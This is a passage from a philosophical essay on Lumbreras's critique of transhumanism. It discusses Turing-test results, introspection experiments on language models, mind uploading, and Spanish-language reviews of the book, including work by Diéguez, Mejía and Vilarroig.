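| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 with a persona as the human much more often than the real person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that models could still pass the Turing test when the researchers extended the conversations to 15 minutes.

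Some of the details strongly support Lumbreras. Asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to identify a machine, perhaps because its training text is full of people describing love or the wind on their faces. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange or tried to override the machine's instructions. Judges also mistook ELIZA for a human in nearly a quarter of games, so the scores partly reflect how easily people are fooled.

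The result gives less support to her proposal to ban human names and avatars. These models had no faces, and a persona conveyed only through writing doubled GPT-4.5's success. Bergen told the university that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make. The ban would not remove the slang or the mistakes, so requiring disclosure that the speaker is a machine would be more effective. That requirement would fit the general call for transparency in her 2018 article.

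The experiment is also a problem for a literal reading of the criterion. Jones and Bergen did not train the models to win. They prompted general-purpose systems. Lumbreras says it might be reasonable to believe a machine is conscious if it passes after training for something else, but a chatbot's success at impersonating a young person is no reason to think it conscious. She can reply that the models had learned from countless examples of conscious people talking. This is a better objection, but it makes the content of the training more important than its purpose.

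### Learned words and untrained abilities

People also learn from others how to express feelings. Parents teach children to say "I missed you" and "I'm sorry", and praise them for it, often before the children mean it. If learning alone made an appearance of feeling inauthentic, a good deal of human affection would be inauthentic too.

Lumbreras's comparison with the husband suggests an answer, since he learned the words but his feeling does not depend on them. Babies cry when a parent leaves, long before they can talk. In 2009, David Matsumoto and Bob Willingham reported that judo athletes blind from birth made much the same faces as sighted athletes after winning or losing a medal match. The blind athletes could not have copied those faces by watching anyone. A language model has no record of such signs of feeling from before it learned the words. But this answer changes the rule, so that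 we now discount a sign of feeling only to the extent that imitation explains it.

The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner designed a test to address the same worry in 2017. They would cut an AI off from the internet and from human writing about consciousness, so that it could not copy human ideas on the subject. They would then see how readily it grasped ideas that come easily to conscious beings, such as swapping bodies with someone or surviving one's own death.

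Lumbreras investigates a machine's history after it passes the test. Schneider and Turner would control that history beforehand, so that a pass could count as evidence of consciousness. They treat a failure as inconclusive, since a conscious baby would fail too. Controlling the history is difficult in practice because language models need vast amounts of human text, and novels, letters and medical notes often discuss feelings. A model trained without such text might not be good enough at language to take the test.

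Language models have shown at least one ability that is hard to explain as imitation. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Anthropic's researchers told a model that they might plant a "thought" in it and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials they added a pattern of activity associated with a particular concept to the model's internal processing, and in control trials they added nothing.

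Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and identified it correctly, in one case as related to capital letters. It did this in about a fifth of trials under the best settings, and some other models did it less often. It reported the injection before the planted concept had influenced its output in a way that would have revealed the answer, so it was not simply reading back its own words.

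*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar question and grades the answers strictly. A model gets no credit for mentioning the right word if it denies noticing an injected thought. It also fails if it answers that it has no thoughts or mental states, which a company's training might have taught it to do.

The model was not trained to detect planted patterns, so its ability to do so looks spontaneous. But it learned words such as "thought" and "notice" from people, and the question itself raised the possibility of a planted pattern. Lumbreras's emergence criterion therefore does not clearly settle the case.

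Lumbreras could fairly object that detecting an internal state is different from experiencing it, since a car can report low oil pressure without feeling anything. In *Lessons* she separates access consciousness, the ability to focus attention on a sensation, from phenomenal consciousness, the awareness itself, and says that computers have simulated only the first. Anthropic's researchers also caution that it is not obvious how philosophical definitions of introspection apply to language models. But if Lumbreras can attribute every ability a machine was not trained to have to access consciousness, no behaviour could ever justify the tentative yes in her criterion, and how the machine had learned would no longer matter.

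### Uploading and a world of imitations

Mistaking appearance for reality would be most serious in mind uploading, because the person who made the mistake might no longer exist. In *Robótica y cyborgs*, Lumbreras warns that machines able to imitate feeling could also imitate a particular person. Many people might then embrace uploading, convinced that life and consciousness had carried over to the new material. She imagines them ending up in an empty world where the last question anyone really asked was "Do you want to upload your mind to the cloud?" and the only voices left are cockatoos talking to one another.

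Nick Bostrom, who is far friendlier to transhumanism, described a similar fear in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He pictured a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody there to enjoy them, like a Disneyland without children. The warning deserves attention because the mistake would be hard to notice. A copy that felt nothing would still tell its family that the procedure had worked, which might persuade them to be uploaded too.

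Chalmers gave the best-known argument for the other side in 1995. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace one neuron in a person's brain with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did, then continue neuron by neuron until the whole brain is silicon. Each part affects its neighbours as before, so the person behaves normally throughout and keeps saying that the sky looks blue.

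If the silicon brain has no experience, the experience must have gone at some point. It might vanish all at once with a single chip, but it would be strange if replacing one neuron in 86 billion did that. Or it might fade, so that halfway through, someone who is thinking clearly sees only a faint tinge of blue while sincerely insisting that the blue is vivid. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational, attentive person could be so wrong, and concludes that the experience most probably stays.

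Some people are this wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, who are blind from brain damage, insist that they can see. But they also explain away obvious evidence, whereas Chalmers's patient reasons normally. A critic would do better to question the chips, because neurons respond to hormones and change with use, and a device that reproduced all of this might have to be very like a living cell. Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the final brain would be conscious. A scanner could copy a living person and leave the original in place, with no reason to think that person had moved into the copy.

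Lumbreras's criterion is little help against Chalmers. She moves from trained imitations to uploading without separating the two kinds of copy, so what follows is an inference from her wording. If a company trained a chatbot on a dead woman's messages until it sounded like her, the criterion would rightly reject it. A faithful brain emulation would instead reproduce her neurons and the connections between them. If the emulation said that it missed her daughter, the words would come from that copied structure, as they would have in the woman herself, and not from training to sound bereaved. The criterion allows words that come from underlying structure.

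In practice the difference could be hard to see. Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons in 1986, but a wiring diagram doesn't show how strongly each connection acts. Engineers copying a human brain would have to fill in such gaps. The criterion would give no reason to object if they did this by measuring cells, but if they kept adjusting the copy until the woman's relatives were satisfied, it would be a trained imitation, like the cockatoo.

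Lumbreras therefore has to rely on the body to rule out a faithful emulation. She argued in 2024 that people do not have bodies but are bodies, and that emotions are physiological responses that nothing could replicate without a biological substrate. The second claim is hard to reconcile with her other writing. She says in *Robótica y cyborgs* that the criterion does not exclude artificial consciousness. In her essay on the image of God, she allows that technologies unlike today's, perhaps including quantum computers, might develop an inner life, and that such machines could share in that image. Even in 2024, when she saw no sign that AI would become conscious, she discussed what would follow if it did.

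If a machine could be conscious without flesh and blood, an upload wouldn't lack consciousness just because it lacked them. Lumbreras's openness to conscious machines fits better with a narrower objection, that an upload might be conscious but would be a different person.

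## How reviewers received the book and where it stands in Spanish debate

The book has four known academic reviews, all from 2020 and 2021. Lluis Oviedo, of the Pontifical University Antonianum in Rome, wrote the earliest and warmest for *Razón y Fe*, three months after the book's publication. He praises the book's balance between description and criticism, and thinks Lumbreras has written a real essay on human nature that makes good use of current science. He raises no objections. In his reading, she asks readers to choose between techno-optimism, with its utopias, and a holistic view of the person as embodied, spiritual and open to transcendence.

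Many people would reject both options. Someone can think Kurzweil's forecasts are fantasy without believing in anything transcendent, and a devout person can expect great things from technology. The choice describes two moods well, but Lumbreras's alternative needs more support than an argument against techno-optimism.

Marta Medina Balguerías, who reviewed the book for *Estudios Eclesiásticos* in 2021, found it clear and enjoyable. She credits Lumbreras's technical training for her competence in the details, and likes that Lumbreras also examines the values behind the technology. But she expects philosophers and theologians to want a deeper treatment of the arguments about human nature, and thinks the book works best as an excellent introduction. This criticism is fair because Lumbreras's case against uploading, for example, depends heavily on what it means to call body and mind inseparable,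 and a short book for general readers doesn't have enough space to settle that.

Comillas, where Lumbreras teaches, publishes both *Razón y Fe* and *Estudios Eclesiásticos*. This connection may explain why the two journals reviewed the book, so their reviews are weak evidence that it attracted attention elsewhere. It doesn't show that the praise was insincere. Medina Balguerías, who also works at Comillas, made a plain criticism, while Oviedo, who works in Rome, made none. It probably matters more that both reviewers belong to pontifical universities, where an embodied spirituality is likely to meet less resistance than it would among philosophers of mind.

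The longest review, about five pages, appeared in *Daimon*, a University of Murcia journal. Santamaría Pérez and Santamaría García open their review with Francis Fukuyama's description of transhumanism as perhaps the most dangerous idea in the world. They note that academics in philosophy and the humanities have written much of the recent literature, alongside some scientists who ask general questions beyond their own field. Lumbreras, an engineer, fits the second group, which may help explain both her command of the technology and the lack of depth that Medina Balguerías noticed.

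Piedra-Alegría, who teaches at the Universidad Nacional in Costa Rica, complains that supporters and opponents of transhumanism tend to give one-sided accounts of each other. He considers Lumbreras an exception, calls her critique moderate, and says she does more than attack the movement's wildest ideas. His reading is a little generous, given how much attention she pays to Kurzweil.

Piedra-Alegría considers embodied spirituality both the book's main contribution and its most controversial part, because it draws on ancestral knowledge and on practices that conventional science has not validated. He doesn't criticize Lumbreras for this, since it brings new subjects into the debate on enhancement. The proposal is worth discussing because it is new, though its novelty is not evidence that it is correct.

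### The introspection objection

Piedra-Alegría's most serious challenge concerns authenticity, a concept Lumbreras uses throughout the book. He points out that nobody can discuss authenticity in her sense without relying on subjective experience. Psychologists had trouble with this reliance long ago, when they debated Wilhelm Wundt's introspective method, and he suggests that the criticisms of that method may apply equally to the book's central proposal.

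Wundt opened a psychology laboratory in Leipzig in 1879. Under controlled conditions, his trained observers reported simple experiences, such as how the beat of a metronome felt. Later psychologists extended introspection to thinking itself, and their results no longer agreed. Oswald Külpe's group in Würzburg reported thoughts without mental images, but Edward Titchener, at Cornell, maintained that careful observers would find images or sensations in them. Nobody could look into another person's mind to see who was right. In 1913 the American psychologist John Watson complained that when introspective results failed to match, psychologists blamed the observer's training. He proposed that they study behaviour instead.

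Lumbreras has the same problem when people's experiences differ. Suppose one woman says giving birth put her in touch with something beyond herself, and another says she felt only pain and then relief. If Lumbreras counts the first report as evidence of a portal to transcendence, a sceptic can count the second as evidence against one. Training the women to observe themselves more carefully wouldn't settle the matter, because the training might teach them what to find.

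According to Piedra-Alegría, Lumbreras is aware of the difficulty and replies that she isn't seeking the usual scientific objectivity, which she thinks often follows materialist and market criteria.

Lumbreras's reply works against someone who thinks that only measurable things are real, since doctors have to ask patients how much pain they are in and sensibly act on the answers. But the point about markets does not help her, because Watson was worried about disagreements that nobody could resolve, and those would arise even in a society without markets. She also relies on ordinary scientific evidence when she writes about oxytocin and the gut, so she can't dismiss objectivity only where it is inconvenient.

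Lumbreras could give a stronger reply, which Piedra-Alegría does not attribute to her. Transhumanists who promise that an uploaded mind will be conscious are also making a claim about subjective experience, and their only evidence would be the upload's own report. If introspection proves nothing, neither side can prove its case, but only the transhumanists are asking people to give up their living bodies on the basis of an unproven claim.

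### Diéguez's secular critique

Antonio Diéguez, of the University of Málaga, reaches several of Lumbreras's conclusions without appealing to anything spiritual. In *Transhumanismo* (2017) he examined in detail the functionalism of Kurzweil and the AI pioneers Hans Moravec and Marvin Minsky. Medina Balguerías found this kind of analysis too brief in Lumbreras's book. Diéguez then turned to human nature and dignity in *Cuerpos inadecuados* ("Inadequate Bodies", 2021). *Reseña de Cuerpos inadecuados* (Matías Quer, 2022) describes that book chapter by chapter.

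Diéguez agrees with Lumbreras that mind uploading is unrealistic, and he sees transhumanism as a secular form of the Gnostic wish to escape the body. He also says transhumanists value pleasure and well-being but not the effort of achieving them, because they look only at results. This is close to Lumbreras's distinction between an action and its product. Someone with no religious beliefs can therefore accept much of what she says about the body and meaning. Diéguez was sceptical of the singularity and doubted that AI could compete with general human intelligence, though the doubt about AI looks much weaker now than in 2021.

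They differ over what is special about human beings. Oviedo reports that Lumbreras's chapter on authenticity traces a trend toward extending the idea of humanity more widely and seeing human distinctiveness as a matter of degree. Diéguez similarly says that philosophers used to distinguish people from animals by their reason, but that people now distinguish themselves from machines by their emotions, since machines appear to reason.

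Lumbreras answers that subjective experience is humanity's most characteristic trait. That may separate people from machines, but not from animals, since she accepts that animals have experiences too. Diéguez gives up the search for a fixed human essence. He argues from evolution that a human being is simply someone born of other human beings, and he supports recognising some primates as non-human persons.

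This disagreement affects what each of them can say against enhancement. In the abstract of *Robótica y cyborgs*, Lumbreras objects to a view of the human being that strips the body of its dignity and denies the spirit. Diéguez thinks dignity is a poor basis for opposing enhancement, partly because people on both sides of questions such as euthanasia appeal to it. He would allow some heritable genetic changes in specific circumstances. Here he follows the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who held that human beings have always used technology to make themselves. Echeverría Ezponda's review, *El transhumanismo desde una perspectiva orteguiana* (2021), is about this connection.

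Diéguez supports his view with the case of the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of twin girls to protect them from HIV. He argues that scientists condemned the experiment because the technique was not yet safe enough, not because they thought such editing wrong in itself. This argument is only partly convincing, because nearly everyone could object on safety grounds, and the prominence of that objection doesn't show that few people also objected to the editing itself.

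Diéguez's own main objection is political: he thinks transhumanism works as an ideology that justifies particular technologies and social changes. His example is the campaign to classify old age as a disease, which, if it succeeded, would make it easier to use treatments that slow or stop ageing. He also worries about technology companies acting as oligopolies without any control, pension systems that could not support much longer lives, and a divide between a few enhanced rich people and everyone else. Lumbreras also raises inequality and criticises the turning of bodies into goods, but she is mainly concerned with what people would lose by accepting a bad idea of what a person is. Diéguez adds an account of who would profit from spreading that idea. His objection would still matter even if the technology worked perfectly and left everyone's humanity intact.

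### Mejía and Vilarroig

Ricardo Mejía, who teaches logic and philosophy of science in Barcelona, is closer to Lumbreras. According to the author biography for his 2025 book *Transhumanismo integral*, he did doctoral work with Shaun Gallagher, a philosopher known for research on embodied cognition, and belongs to the Spanish Society of Catholic Scientists. Both influences appear in the book. In his *Daimon* review, Ignasi Fuster Camp explains that Mejía treats flesh as part of the person rather than an external object. Like Lumbreras, Mejía finds both dualism and materialism in transhumanism.

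Mejía's "integral transhumanism" adapts the integral humanism of the Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. He spends six chapters criticising projects that would replace the human being and six developing an alternative that would use technology to remove unnecessary suffering. He is open to some enhancement beyond medicine and asks when it would be right to alter a person's genetic code, but does not settle the question. He judges a change by whether it is a way of caring for the person or damages their identity. This test is hard to apply to an embryo, whose later identity will depend partly on the change.

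Non-believers could accept the test, but other parts of Mejía's case require faith. He draws on Church teaching about the embryo and, according to Fuster Camp, treats human vulnerability as a mystery that awaits salvation. Lumbreras also values vulnerability, but her reason concerns human relationships, not salvation.

Jaime Vilarroig, of CEU Cardenal Herrera University, is much more hostile to transhumanism than Lumbreras is. Carla María Juárez Pinto (2026), a reviewer from the same university, calls his 95-page *Más allá de lo humano* ("Beyond the Human", 2025) an implacable critique, whereas Piedra-Alegría called Lumbreras's critique moderate. Vilarroig argues that immortality is impossible, because accidents and illness would still kill people and no system escapes entropy, the tendency towards disorder. He also thinks it undesirable, because life would drag on through ever worse stages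 of old age.

Rocío López García-Torres (2025), another colleague who reviewed the book, reports that he illustrates this with Tithonus, who in Greek myth received eternal life but not eternal youth. The example doesn't work against transhumanists, because they want to stop ageing as well as death. Boredom, which Vilarroig also mentions, is a better objection to living forever, but it hardly counts against an extra fifty healthy years. Diéguez more carefully dismisses immortality as an illusion but thinks science might achieve radical life extension. He cites mice that lived 13% longer after María Blasco's team lengthened their telomeres, the protective ends of chromosomes.

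Vilarroig relies on Jürgen Habermas, Fukuyama and Michael Sandel to argue against enhancement. Habermas fears that people whose parents chose their genes would feel less free, and Sandel wants parents to receive children as gifts. Diéguez had already answered part of this in 2021. He said that Habermas and Fukuyama concentrate on extreme cases, such as parents choosing traits on a whim, and that genes do not determine a life so fully that editing them would abolish freedom. Vilarroig adds that a society of perfected people would be a hell of sameness, a worry that Lumbreras also put to Vita-More.

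None of these arguments needs a religious premise. Vilarroig brings in religion by describing transhumanism as a secular faith that reverses Christianity, since Christians believe that God became human and transhumanists hope that humans will become gods. Lumbreras makes a milder comparison when she treats Kurzweil's singularity as a secular hope. The comparison is an interesting observation about the movement's appeal, but resembling a religion doesn't make a belief false, and a Christian can't easily suggest that it does without casting doubt on Christianity too.

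Lumbreras's position depends on religion less than Mejía's and more than Diéguez's. Her main claims about the body, authenticity and meaning do not require God, but embodied spirituality assumes there is something transcendent to reach.

### Evidence of influence

It is unclear whether later Spanish-language authors have drawn on Lumbreras's book. Quer, Fuster Camp, Juárez Pinto and López García-Torres do not mention her in their reviews, but reviewers rarely list everything an author has read. Similarities between the books are poor evidence of influence because much of this debate is older than her book. Diéguez published *Transhumanismo* three years before it. Vilarroig explains in the opening pages released by CEU Ediciones (2025) that he reworked earlier pieces, including a 2014 publication on the philosopher Juan David García Bacca and 2015 conference papers on immortality and suffering.

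The four reviews show that a few academics took the book seriously soon after it appeared. They give little evidence of how it affected the general readers Lumbreras seems to have written it for.
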